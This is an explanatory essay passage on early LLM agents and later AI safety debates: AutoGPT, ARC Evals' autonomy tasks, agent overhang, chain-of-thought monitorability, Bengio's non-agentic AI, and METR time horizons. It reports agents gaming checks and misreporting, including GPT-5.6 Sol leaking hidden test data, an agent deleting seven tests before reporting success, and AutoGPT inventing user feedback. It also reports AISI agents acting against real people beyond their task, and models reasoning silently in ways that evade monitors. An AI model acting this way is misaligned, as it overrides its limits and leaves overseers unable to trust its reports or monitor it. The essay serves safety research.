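ChatGPT was running a short agent loop when it did this, but it lacked AutoGPT's independence because a person had chosen the tools. Mialon and colleagues concluded that a person working with GPT-4 and plugins gave the best results for the time spent. The evidence in late 2023 therefore favored a tool with a person in charge over an agent left alone, at least for looking things up.

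The comparison has limits. The researchers treated the plugin score as an estimate of what GPT-4 could do under ideal conditions, because plugins kept changing and nobody could repeat the test exactly. They also suspected that AutoGPT's settings for calling GPT-4 were partly to blame for its results. GAIA tests only question answering, which tools already do, so an agent that was no better at it might still have been useful if it could book a trip or fix a program.

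Later agents did much better on the same kind of questions. The best one in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) scored 64.8% on the 165 questions that have public answers.

### Twelve jobs for a rogue agent

ARC Evals tested longer jobs because it was worried about agents that could make money, rent computers and copy themselves without human help. Its paper, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), describes four agents and twelve tasks. The easiest task was to search a computer's files for a password. The hardest included stealing a student's login details with a fake email, which the researchers intercepted, and retraining a language model to handle longer texts.

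Three of the agents used GPT-4 and one used Claude. Each tried every task once, making 48 runs. The researchers graded nine runs as successes, three as partial successes and 36 as failures. All four agents found the password, but none completed any of the eight hardest tasks. The researchers didn't time people on the same tasks, so there is no human score for comparison.

In the email task, which had the student's consent, the agent did many things right but still failed. The main agent told a helper to research the student but left out that the student was at Harvard, and the helper researched somebody else with the same name. The agent then drafted a fluent invitation based on the wrong person's interests. To copy Harvard's login page, it summarized the page and built a new one from the summary, but the new page looked nothing like the original. After more than a hundred actions, it got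 stuck clicking on the wrong part of a web-hosting company's sign-up form.

Kinniment and colleagues also reported invented results, unrealistic plans and agents that mistook bugs in their code for password problems. More than half of one agent's failed tasks ended in a repetitive loop. The agent built on Claude had to make sure its own scaffold would restart after a crash. It tested its work with a command that would have shut down the scaffold, and with it the agent, if the real scaffold had been running on that machine.

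Some conditions favored the agents. When a model refused to do something unethical, a person replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task", because the researchers wanted to measure ability, not willingness. They were confident that these agents were far from surviving on their own, but much less confident about the next generation, and warned that better scaffolds, further training or larger models could each change the result.

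### How small errors add up

Long jobs are hard partly because each step is another chance to fail. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes a job of *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% reliability per step, an agent would complete a 20-step job only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), even though it would usually get through a few steps without a mistake.

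An agent that catches its own mistakes does much better. Suppose it notices 80% of its errors and tries once more, again with a 95% chance of success:

- It gets the step right the first time: 0.95
- It fails, notices and then succeeds: 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.038
- It gets the step right in the end: 0.95 + 0.038 = 0.988
- It completes 20 steps: 0.988²⁰ = 79%

| Length of job | No recovery (95% per step) | With recovery (98.8% per step) |
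|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 77% | 94% |
| 20 steps | 36% | 79% |
| 50 steps | 8% | 55% |
| 100 steps | 0.6% | 30% |

Recovering from errors cuts the agent's error rate per step from 5% to 1.2%, so its chance of success drops to one half after about 57 steps instead of about 13. A modest improvement in a model can therefore turn an agent that almost never finishes a long job into one that often does.

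Error recovery helps only when an agent detects its errors, which the 2023 agents did poorly. An agent that detects only 20% of its errors would complete the 20-step job 44% of the time, little better than an agent with no recovery.

AutoGPT's success rate per step was probably below 95%. It scored 14.4% on GAIA's Level 1 questions. If every question took five independent steps, that score would correspond to a success rate of about 68% per step. Many of the questions took fewer steps, which would make the rate even lower.

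Real steps aren't independent, so the calculation can be wrong in either direction. It overestimates how often retries succeed. An agent that fails because it has misunderstood something will often fail again for the same reason, especially if its prompt has hardly changed. If a second attempt works only half the time, the 20-step job succeeds 54% of the time instead of 79%. Errors also affect later steps. Once the helper had researched the wrong student, every step that used its work was wasted, however well the agent carried it out.

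But the simple formula is too pessimistic when failures cluster in certain jobs. An agent that never fails on half of its jobs and is 90% reliable per step on the other half has an average reliability of 95%, but it completes 56% of its 20-step jobs rather than the 36% the formula gives. The ARC Evals results look like this, with one task that every agent could do and eight that none could.

*PotARCin* (2026) measured a similar effect in newer models, using puzzles with five linked parts. GPT-5.4 got all five parts right 46.6% of the time, compared with the 34.0% that its scores on the separate parts would predict if errors were independent. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 58.2% and 40.0%. The parts of a puzzle aren't steps in an agent's job, but the same caution applies when multiplying success rates.

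### The loop, the model or the training

To find out why the agents failed, researchers needed to change one part of the system at a time. They did this only in some cases, and every part they changed affected the agents' performance.

When Yang and colleagues changed the model, ALFWorld scores ranged from zero to almost 50%. But GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differed both in how OpenAI had trained them and in general ability, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

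The ARC Evals study has some evidence that training affected performance. One of its agents used an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't finished training to be helpful and harmless. The released version completed a few more tasks with a similar scaffold, although nobody had trained it specifically for those tasks. But the early version also had a much smaller context window, which could explain some of the difference. Zhou and colleagues suspected that their agents explored so little and overlooked small changes on a page because OpenAI had trained its models mainly to respond to the conversation in front of them. They didn't test this, and their scaffold may have contributed, because it showed the model only its most recent action.

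It is just as hard to isolate how much the scaffold contributed to the agents' failures, because the same change could help one model and hurt another. When Yang and colleagues added suggestions from the small trained models to AutoGPT's prompts in ALFWorld, GPT-4's score rose from 48.5% to 51.5%, but GPT-3.5 kept following bad suggestions and fell from 7.5% to 3.0%. In WebArena, the sentence about impossible tasks lowered GPT-4's overall score from 14.41% to 11.70% but raised GPT-3.5's from 6.16% to 8.75%, mostly because GPT-3.5 then recognised more of the impossible tasks.

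To separate the three causes, researchers would have had to test several scaffolds on several models, running each model both before and after training on long chains of actions. Outside researchers could vary the scaffold and choose among the available models, but they couldn't train GPT-4, so they couldn't find out whether a version with that training would have done well in AutoGPT's original loop.

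## What the wave changed in plans for safe AI

The agents of 2023 struggled with simple tasks such as buying the right storage box, so some people who feared advanced AI concluded that this was the best time to build them. Others thought that programs like AutoGPT might be a safer kind of agent than the ones they had expected. Anyone who still hoped to keep AI as a tool now had to explain what would stop hobbyists from turning it into an agent.

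### Building agents while the models are weak

Mowshowitz's fallback was to build agents early to avoid an agent overhang. Agents built on weak models are limited in what they can do and improve gradually, which gives people warnings and chances to correct mistakes. If people waited until models were strong, dangerous agents could appear as soon as somebody wrote a good scaffold. Mowshowitz therefore welcomed AutoGPT and wanted experiments to find out how much damage such programs could do at every step.

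Mowshowitz suggested an online game as a test. An agent would get a goal such as collecting as much gold as possible, in a world where the best way to do that is to take over. The game would need to include a real way to gain power, such as extra accounts that players can buy with the game's currency. He also saw that an agent that could win by persuading human players might use the same skill outside the game, so the test would become unsafe at about the point where it became informative.

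In July, Christiano (2023), who had helped to start ARC Evals, put rough numbers on the overhang argument in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. Companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models. He argued that if they invested only millions in agents, easy improvements would accumulate like "dry tinder" until that investment grew. Making those improvements early brings powerful AI closer but leaves fewer for later, so progress then slows. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day now would slow it by half a day later, though he was open to anything from zero to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day of technical safety work will be worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful, because researchers will be able to study systems closer to the dangerous ones.

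If each day lost now adds *r* days later, and each later day is worth *v* present days, the net gain is *rv* − 1 present days for each day lost.

| Time given back | Later day worth the same | Later day worth twice as much | Later day worth four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 days | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 days | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Christiano called himself ambivalent about improving the design of agents, though he leaned towards thinking it good on balance, partly because he considered this kind of agent unusually safe. He strongly discouraged anyone from speeding up agents as a safety project. He did want evaluators to publish what they learned about agents' abilities and limits, and made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing information about models' abilities were five to ten times as large as the harm from any acceleration.

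Evaluators have to build the agent themselves to find an overhang before somebody exploits it. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes describes how ARC Evals, which she led, wrote a small amount of code around a model before testing it. ARC Evals was doing this before AutoGPT appeared, but the wave strengthened the case for it, because a test of the chat model alone would have missed what hobbyists did with it within weeks. One reader of Christiano's post sensibly argued that a careful imitation of ChaosGPT in a controlled setting is useful if people are going to build ChaosGPT anyway, but that building a better version nobody else would have tried is not obviously an improvement.

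Early agents could also speed up the development of later ones. Successful agents attract customers and investors, and an agent that can program can help write its successor. Christiano addressed this only in a footnote. He had seen people assert that progress builds momentum but hadn't seen the argument spelled out, and he thought the previous ten years of AI were evidence against it.

His own accounting limits how long the overhang argument applies, though. If people sped up every part of AI development by a day, powerful AI would arrive a day sooner, so on average speedups give no time back. Only speedups in neglected areas do. Agents were arguably neglected in July 2023, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies now increasingly deploy their best models as agents on long tasks. Speeding up agents in 2026 may therefore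 no longer give half a day back.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum described another kind of overhang, in planning. Even if nobody builds agents, people keep improving tools that plan and forecast. When somebody builds an agent with goals, it can use those tools to plan far better than a first agent otherwise would. The post raised the possibility that people should speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning tools. It also suggested that some safety research could backfire. For example, a technique for understanding models might take them from slightly worse than humans at planning to slightly better. An agent would gain more from this than humans, who could already plan at the human level.

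This assumes that the agent and the planner are separate systems and the agent is the weaker one. AutoGPT had no such division, because GPT-4 did the planning and the code around it, the scaffold, had no judgment of its own. If developers build agents from the same models as tools, slowing development of the tools also slows development of the agents. Developers can speed up only the scaffold separately, as Mowshowitz had proposed.

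### Whether small failures teach anything

Early agents are useful as a warning only if people respond to what goes wrong. Mowshowitz doubted that they would. He predicted that evaluators of a GPT-5-level model would find something everyone had previously agreed should block its release, and that the people involved would then announce safeguards, change the standard and release it anyway. A critic of Christiano's post, just as pessimistic, saw no workable plan for reacting when dangerous abilities arrive and wanted hard limits immediately.

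Weak agents can prepare people for strong ones only if both fail in the same way. AutoGPT resubmitted finished code and invented user feedback, and the natural lesson was that agents didn't work. That lesson did little to prepare people for the agents of 2026, which got into trouble because they could do so much. Failures from incompetence may even have misled people by making agents look harmless.

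The evidence that people learn from agents' failures is better for capable agents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in August 2026 that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs tests. It resumed most of its evaluations about two months later.

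So a limited failure did change what AISI does. But AISI studies dangerous AI and has no product to sell, so changing was easier for it than it would be for a company. Several organisations' agents did unintended things during tests that year, and AISI made these changes only after an incident of its own. The overhang argument depends on companies reacting the same way even when a pause would lose them customers.

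### Goals and plans in plain English

Before language models, many safety researchers expected agents to come from reinforcement learning, with goals hidden among the millions of numbers in a neural network. AutoGPT's goals were in a text file. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that this makes a very large difference. They use "language agent" to mean a scaffold around a language model that stores the agent's beliefs, desires and plans as ordinary sentences.

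Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that researchers at Stanford and Google filled with 25 characters. Each character had a short written backstory, and the scaffold kept a list of everything the character observed. GPT-3.5 rated the importance of each memory, drew general conclusions from the memories and wrote a plan for the day. A character named Sam Moore woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking for votes. By evening, the town was discussing his chances. Anyone could read Sam's plan to find out why he was talking to a neighbor.

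Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents help with three difficulties:

- **Rewarding the wrong thing.** Researchers once trained an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the brick over. A language agent gets the instruction in English, and a model like GPT-4 knows that flipping the brick isn't stacking it.
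- **Learning the wrong goal.** Another trained agent had to open chests with keys, and keys were scarce during training. When researchers put it in a place with many keys and few chests, it went on collecting keys. A language agent can work out that spare keys are useless.
- **Hidden reasons.** Nobody can read a goal directly from the numbers in a network, but anyone can read a language agent's plan, and an overseer can stop it before it acts.

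They then estimate how much this reduces the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), starting from four probabilities given by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Each probability assumes that somebody builds AGI and that the earlier steps hold.

| Step | Carlsmith | With large reductions | With modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that rarely seeks power is much harder to build than similar AGI without that limit | 40% | 4% | 20% |
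| Some systems meet situations that make them seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| They go on to disempower humanity permanently | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | about 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The multiplication is correct, but the reductions all depend on the same premise, that the text determines and reveals what the agent is trying to do. If the premise is false, none of the three reductions applies. Somebody who is 90% confident in it, and accepts the large reductions, should put the risk at about 1% (0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 10%). That is about twenty times the lower estimate of 0.05%, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the premise is wrong.

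The estimates also exclude people who misuse an agent on purpose. ChaosGPT's goals were perfectly readable.

Herd held a more cautious version of this view. He argued that language model "cognitive architectures", his term for models with added memory and planning code, are easy to align, at least on the surface. The user can ask one to make money selling shoes and also make the world a better place, and it will try to do both. The user can also tell it to track its spending and check in when it reaches a limit. Herd had informally tested how GPT-4 handled conflicts between profit and ethics, and found that it did remarkably well. He did not think this settled whether people would state the right goals, or whether an agent would keep them over time.

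A reader objected that Herd was crediting the scaffold with scruples that OpenAI had trained into GPT-4 at great expense, and that other people could train them out of a model they ran themselves. Herd agreed that agents benefit greatly from such training. This weakens the claim considerably, because the same English instruction could have quite different results with a different model.

### What the model isn't told, and what it doesn't write

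Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered it unlikely that the model inside a language agent would have its own goals and write plans that secretly serve them. They argued that the model has no reason to mislead, because the scaffold doesn't tell it that its answers control an agent. The model also remembers nothing between calls, so it could pursue a long scheme only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.

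The first part of this was already untrue of AutoGPT, which they list as a language agent. Its system message contained an instruction to make decisions independently and a list of commands the model could use. Smallville fits their description somewhat better, since many of its prompts were only requests to rate a memory or suggest what a character would do next.

The part about notes is stronger, but a scheme may not need notes, because the same model processes every prompt. If it reaches an unstated conclusion from the agent's situation today, it will probably reach the same one from a similar prompt tomorrow.

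A commenter on the philosophers' post expected developers to train special versions of models to act as agents, which would in effect teach the model its role. The philosophers replied that this would be a different kind of system, and that they had claimed only that some ways of building agents are safer than others. The commenter accepted that but doubted that people would stick to the safer way if the other worked better or made more money.

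Christiano faced the same objection. He had argued that a human would approve of AutoGPT's individual steps, and that a good scaffold lets weaker and therefore safer models reach a given level of ability. A critic on LessWrong replied that the quickest route to good agents was reinforcement learning on complicated tasks from start to finish, which lets a model do more of its planning internally. Christiano guessed that such training would make at most a marginal difference to how well agents worked, and much of his case for their safety depended on that guess.

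Both sides were arguing about whether a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, shows what drives its behavior. Some evidence in 2023 already suggested that it might not. When researchers hinted at a wrong answer in the prompt, GPT-3.5 and an early Claude sometimes argued for that answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that nobody would give a language agent a biased prompt, and that they couldn't reproduce the effect with GPT-4. But an agent loop fills the prompt with whatever the agent finds on the web, and some of that will be biased.

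By 2025 the hope had narrowed. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including Bengio, recommended reading models' reasoning for signs of bad intent, but warned that this would miss some misbehavior and might not remain possible. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning, which makes it harder for them to hide anything there.

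The later evidence is worse for monitoring. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models which predict text better can reason better without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they do write. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

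On 2 December, AISI published its own measurements. Its researchers gave models mathematics problems and allowed no written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models in the test was about six minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving out particular content when told to, though this remained difficult over tens of thousands of words. Taylor and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

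These tests measured how well models do mathematics on instruction, which doesn't show that they would plot when left alone. But the very low risk estimates of 2023 rested on the premise that a model must write down even a short plan in order to carry it out, and that is no longer a safe assumption if a model can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics silently. Plans in plain English are still worth reading, particularly on jobs too long to hold in one prompt, but an innocent plan is now weaker evidence of innocent intentions.

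### A tool that nobody is allowed to convert

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conceded that it might be safer not to build agents at all. Bengio argued for this approach in May 2023 in *AI Scientists*, which proposed AI that would form theories about the world and answer questions but never act. He thought this would avoid the alignment problem. *Annotated reply to Bengio's AI Scientists*, a commentary on LessWrong, compares the idea to earlier proposals for Tool AI.

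In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio writes that he is quite confident that people could build superhuman question-answerers that are safe because they have no goals. But somebody could defeat this design by writing a wrapper that asks the system how to achieve a goal and carries out the answers, which is "exactly what Auto-GPT did". Unlike Karnofsky in 2012, Bengio didn't rely on people to refrain from doing this. Somebody therefore has to prevent others from departing from the safe recipe, in addition to finding one.

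A non-agentic design addresses the drive claim, the worry that a capable model will start to act like an agent by itself. The hobbyists of 2023 showed that the attempt claim, the worry that people will try to turn models into agents, was the more immediate problem, and no design can solve that alone. If a system gives honest, accurate answers about which action would best achieve a goal, it will give them to a program running in a loop as readily as to a person, and better answers make that loop more dangerous.

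How much a rule could help depends on how many people have access. Suppose each person with access to a dangerous model independently has a one-in-a-million chance of turning it into a harmful agent. The chance that at least one of *n* people does so is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

| People with access | Chance that somebody does it |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 100 million | practically certain |

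Bengio suggests that cutting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much. That is true if the initial risk is small. Reducing the number of people with access from a million to 1,000 cuts the risk from 63% to 0.1%. But reducing it from 100 million, roughly the number of ChatGPT users he mentions, to 100,000 cuts the risk only tenfold. A rule therefore has to keep access very narrow or directly stop people from wrapping AI tools to make agents.

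Bengio called for a ban on giving autonomy to systems more capable than GPT-4, backed by national laws and international agreements. He thought rivals such as the United States, China and Russia might agree because a rogue AI would threaten them all. In the FAQ he also suggested not releasing the code and internal settings of the most dangerous general systems to the public, so that a company could still close the account of anyone who turned one into an agent. The ban didn't happen, and companies now sell agents far more capable than GPT-4.

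In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a more detailed design called Scientist AI. It combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts include estimates of uncertainty, so the system should give a probability where a chat model might confidently make something up. The researchers want it to explain the world from observations rather than imitate or please people, because they think the latter aims could teach a model to deceive people or try to preserve itself.

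*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a version of Armstrong's older argument against Bengio's design. Asked how to cure cancer, the system might list steps that include building an agent to do it. The design answers part of this objection, because a system that only estimates what is true has no incentive to favor a plan that gives it power. But if building an agent is the most promising way to cure cancer, an honest system will report that, and the person who asked can then build one.

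The 2025 proposal deals with wrapping mainly by assuming that other people will build agents. Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for them. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and the scaffold blocks the action if the estimate is too high. This deliberately puts a non-agentic system inside an agent loop as a safety check. It could make a careful company's agents much safer if the estimates are good. But it has no effect on an agent whose owner leaves it out, and AutoGPT's users could switch off their approval prompt with a single option.

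## Whether better wrappers or better models made agents work, 2024 to 2026

Scaffolds, models and training methods all changed between AutoGPT and the agents that companies sell in 2026. The explanation for the failure of 2023 depends on which change mattered most. If it was the scaffolds, GPT-4 was good enough and the hobbyists used it badly. If it was the models' general ability, the hobbyists had roughly the right idea too early. If it was training in how to act, GPT-4 lacked something that no prompt could supply, which is close to what the sceptics had said.

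### Narrower jobs and fixed steps

Neither BabyAGI nor AutoGPT became a program that could start and run a business on its own. Nakajima archived the original BabyAGI in September 2024 and reused the name for an experimental framework in which an agent builds its own library of functions. Significant Gravitas turned AutoGPT into a platform on which users connect ready-made blocks that each perform one action. Users who build automations this way decide in advance most of what the original AutoGPT left to the model.

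In spring 2024, researchers at Princeton University released SWE-agent, which kept the agent loop but only fixed problems in existing software. They designed its commands around the mistakes that language models make. Its file viewer showed about 100 lines at a time, and its editor rejected any change that broke the code's syntax. When a command ran correctly but produced no output, the scaffold returned a message explaining this so that the model wouldn't mistake the lack of output for failure.

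The SWE-agent scaffold was tested on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from GitHub. The model gets a description of the problem and the project's code, and automated tests then check whether its changes work. On a subset of 300 problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11% with a plain command line and 18% with SWE-agent. The scaffold alone produced a large gain, but more than four fifths of the problems remained unsolved.

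Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, distinguished "workflows", in which prewritten code sets the order of steps, from agents, in which the model directs the process. It advised developers to start with the simplest design that works and add complexity only when needed. When building its own SWE-bench agent, Anthropic spent more time on the tools than on the overall prompt. The model kept making mistakes with file locations given relative to the current folder until the tool required full locations. AutoGPT's misleadingly named "Evaluate Code" command had needed a similar fix.

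A fixed sequence of steps prevents the kind of drift seen in BabyAGI, but it also prevents useful changes of plan. *45 Thoughts About Agents*, an essay from early 2026, gives Google's Gemini Deep Research as an example. The program writes a research plan and carries it out, but if the fifth step shows that another topic needs attention, a rigid plan can't be changed to include it. The essay reserves the word "agent" for systems that pursue a goal robustly when something unexpected happens. By that standard, much of what companies called agents in 2024 was automation that used a language model.

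### Why Herd's forecast was early

Around the end of 2024, Seth Herd returned to his prediction of an internet full of bots and offered explanations for the slower progress. His most developed explanation was that step-by-step reasoning had worked less well than he expected. Herd thinks human thought relies heavily on talking oneself through a problem, but people seldom write all of that down, so a model trained on their writing has too few examples of it to learn from. OpenAI's o1 and similar "reasoning models" needed special training to reason well in steps.

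Herd also hadn't expected agents to have so much trouble with web pages. Pages are written in HTML, a text format that a language model should be able to read, but the HTML on real sites is reportedly messy. Developers spent their time working around pages that their agents misread. Newer agents looked at an image of the page instead of its HTML.

The remaining explanation was that companies had been more enthusiastic about investing in better models than in better agents, and Herd saw this starting to change.

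Two of these explanations place the problem mostly in the model. Better reasoning came from training, and reading a page by sight requires a model that can see. Only the lack of investment leaves open the possibility that a better scaffold around GPT-4 would have produced good agents. Christiano had described such neglect as dry tinder in 2023. But SWE-agent's results suggest that the gains available from better scaffolding were limited. A careful academic team, working on one kind of job with a newer model than AutoGPT had at first, got from 11% to 18%.

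### How developers train a model to act

Most pretraining text is finished work. A programmer publishes the program that runs, not the versions that crashed or the debugging that fixed them. A model trained only on such text has learned from few examples of people noticing a mistake partway through a task and recovering from it. In an agent loop, the model's own mistakes accumulate in the prompt, which becomes less and less like the text it learned to continue well.

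Reinforcement learning lets the model practise on its own mistakes. A common version works like this:

1. The developer picks a task with a result that a program can check, such as a bug and a set of tests that fail until somebody fixes it.
2. The model attempts the task several times in an agent loop. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. The checking program gives each attempt a reward, for instance 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't.
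4. Training adjusts the model's internal settings so that the actions in better-than-average attempts become more likely and those in worse attempts become less likely.

Suppose two attempts out of eight pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each successful attempt counts as 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failed one as 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The method is crude because it credits every action in a successful attempt, including useless ones. Over many thousands of tasks, though, reading an error message will appear in successful attempts more often than resubmitting the same code. This training would discourage Weather-Master's habit of repeatedly sending finished code for review.

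The method works only on tasks the model can already complete some of the time. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that succeeds 14% of the time, about AutoGPT's rate on the easiest GAIA questions, has a 70% chance of at least one success in eight attempts (1 − 0.86⁸). At 0.4%, AutoGPT's rate on the middle level, the chance is about 3%. The model therefore needs general ability from pretraining first, and better pretraining lets it learn from harder tasks.

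OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. *45 Thoughts About Agents* calls the first reasoning model "roughly, the first model trained as an agent" and sees a sharp acceleration in METR's measurements from about then. The phrase needs "roughly" because OpenAI trained o1 to write out its reasoning, but not to operate other software. Still, a long chain of reasoning has some of the structure of an agent's job, since the model has to try something, notice that it has failed and try something else. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to teach o3, released in April 2025, when to search the web or run code.

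The need for a checkable result also shaped where agents improved. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics. Reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

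A model can also learn to satisfy the checker without doing the job. In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard agent loop. In some runs the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR couldn't settle on a single time horizon for the model because the result depended heavily on how it counted the cheating runs. It thought the prompts in its scaffold could also affect how often a model cheats, so training may not be the only cause.

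*45 Thoughts About Agents* describes a milder form of the same problem in everyday use. An agent was told to change some code and make all the tests pass. After ten minutes it reported success, but it had mentioned in passing that it would remove seven tests because, it said, they didn't suit the new code. AutoGPT had claimed user feedback that didn't exist, whereas this agent had done most of the work and was good enough at reaching the stated target to find a shortcut.

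### A hundred lines of code

The cleanest way to separate the model's effect from the scaffold's is to test different models in the same scaffold, as Yang and colleagues did with AutoGPT in 2023. SWE-bench's developers set up a separate ranking for this purpose in 2025, because their main one mixed simple loops with complex systems that made many attempts and reviewed them. Every model in the new ranking runs in mini-SWE-agent, a basic agent loop that offers only a command line. The developers don't tune the setup to raise scores.

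The agent itself is about 100 lines of Python, plus roughly another hundred to connect it to a model and a computer. It is about as long as Nakajima's original script. SWE-agent's developers, who also wrote this smaller agent, describe it as a test of whether an agent a hundred times simpler than SWE-agent could work nearly as well.

It worked far better than SWE-agent had with the models of 2024. The project first advertised a score of 65% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people had checked for clarity and solvability. SWE-bench's project page later listed more than 70%, and the agent's documentation now lists more than 74%. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 11% on the earlier subset with a plain command line.

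These numbers aren't exactly comparable. The Verified set is easier because it excludes badly described and impossible problems. The second version of mini-SWE-agent also changed how the model names its commands, and SWE-bench warns against comparing results across the two versions. Neither difference could plausibly explain the rise from 11% to 74%, so most of the improvement must have come from the models.

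That is strong evidence against the idea that people failed in 2023 because they hadn't found the right elaborate design. AutoGPT had layered memory, helper agents and a required field for self-criticism, while mini-SWE-agent has only a command line and a record of what has happened so far. The carefully designed commands that helped GPT-4 Turbo so much in 2024 mattered much less once models could use ordinary ones reliably.

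The comparison has two gaps. First, nobody has published a run of the original AutoGPT, with its April 2023 prompts, on 2026 models, and some of its flaws, such as a command with a misleading name, would probably still hurt its performance. Second, the scaffold is simple partly because it gives the model a command line, which lets the model write any tool it lacks and draw on the decades of other people's work already in the operating system.

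The scores also don't show which improvement in the models mattered. The later models had more training in taking actions, but they were also better at predicting text and had more knowledge of programming.

### From five minutes to a working week

METR's time horizons cover more kinds of job and go back further. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's paper from March 2025, introduced the method. Researchers time people with relevant expertise as they do a set of tasks. An agent then attempts the same tasks, and the researchers fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the time people needed. The horizon is the human completion time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent can run, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

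| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 5 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 144-fold in 35 months, doubling about every five months. METR revised its task set during this period, so the rows don't all come from exactly the same test.

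The later figures are also the least certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The range is so wide because METR had few tasks that long and had often guessed how long a person would need. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. By early March, the forecast already looked much too low to her.

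In November 2026 METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

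*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the curve to account for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts in which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable, because a systematic error as large as the ordinary differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of one "work week" could then mean anything from about two working days to more than two work weeks.

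*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) identifies a problem that bears more directly on GPT-4. Fithian used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time a person needs to do it, and found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. An agent that can do three-minute tasks is therefore not far from doing half-hour ones. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold increase, but it is much harder.

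GPT-4 was near the start of that flat stretch, so a modest improvement in the model could move an agent from jobs that people hardly bother to delegate to jobs that would take a person half an hour. Better error recovery has a similar effect, since an agent that notices more of its mistakes finishes far more of its long jobs. People who concluded from AutoGPT's results that agents were very far from useful work may have overestimated the distance, even if they judged the results fairly.

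### Whether training caused the speed-up

If training to act made the difference, progress should have accelerated when developers began doing it on a large scale. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, argues that it did. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. For models released in 2024 and 2025, the post puts the doubling time at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The post also checks the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, because developers concentrate on coding and might have improved nothing else. Progress on the index also became about twice as fast in early 2024.

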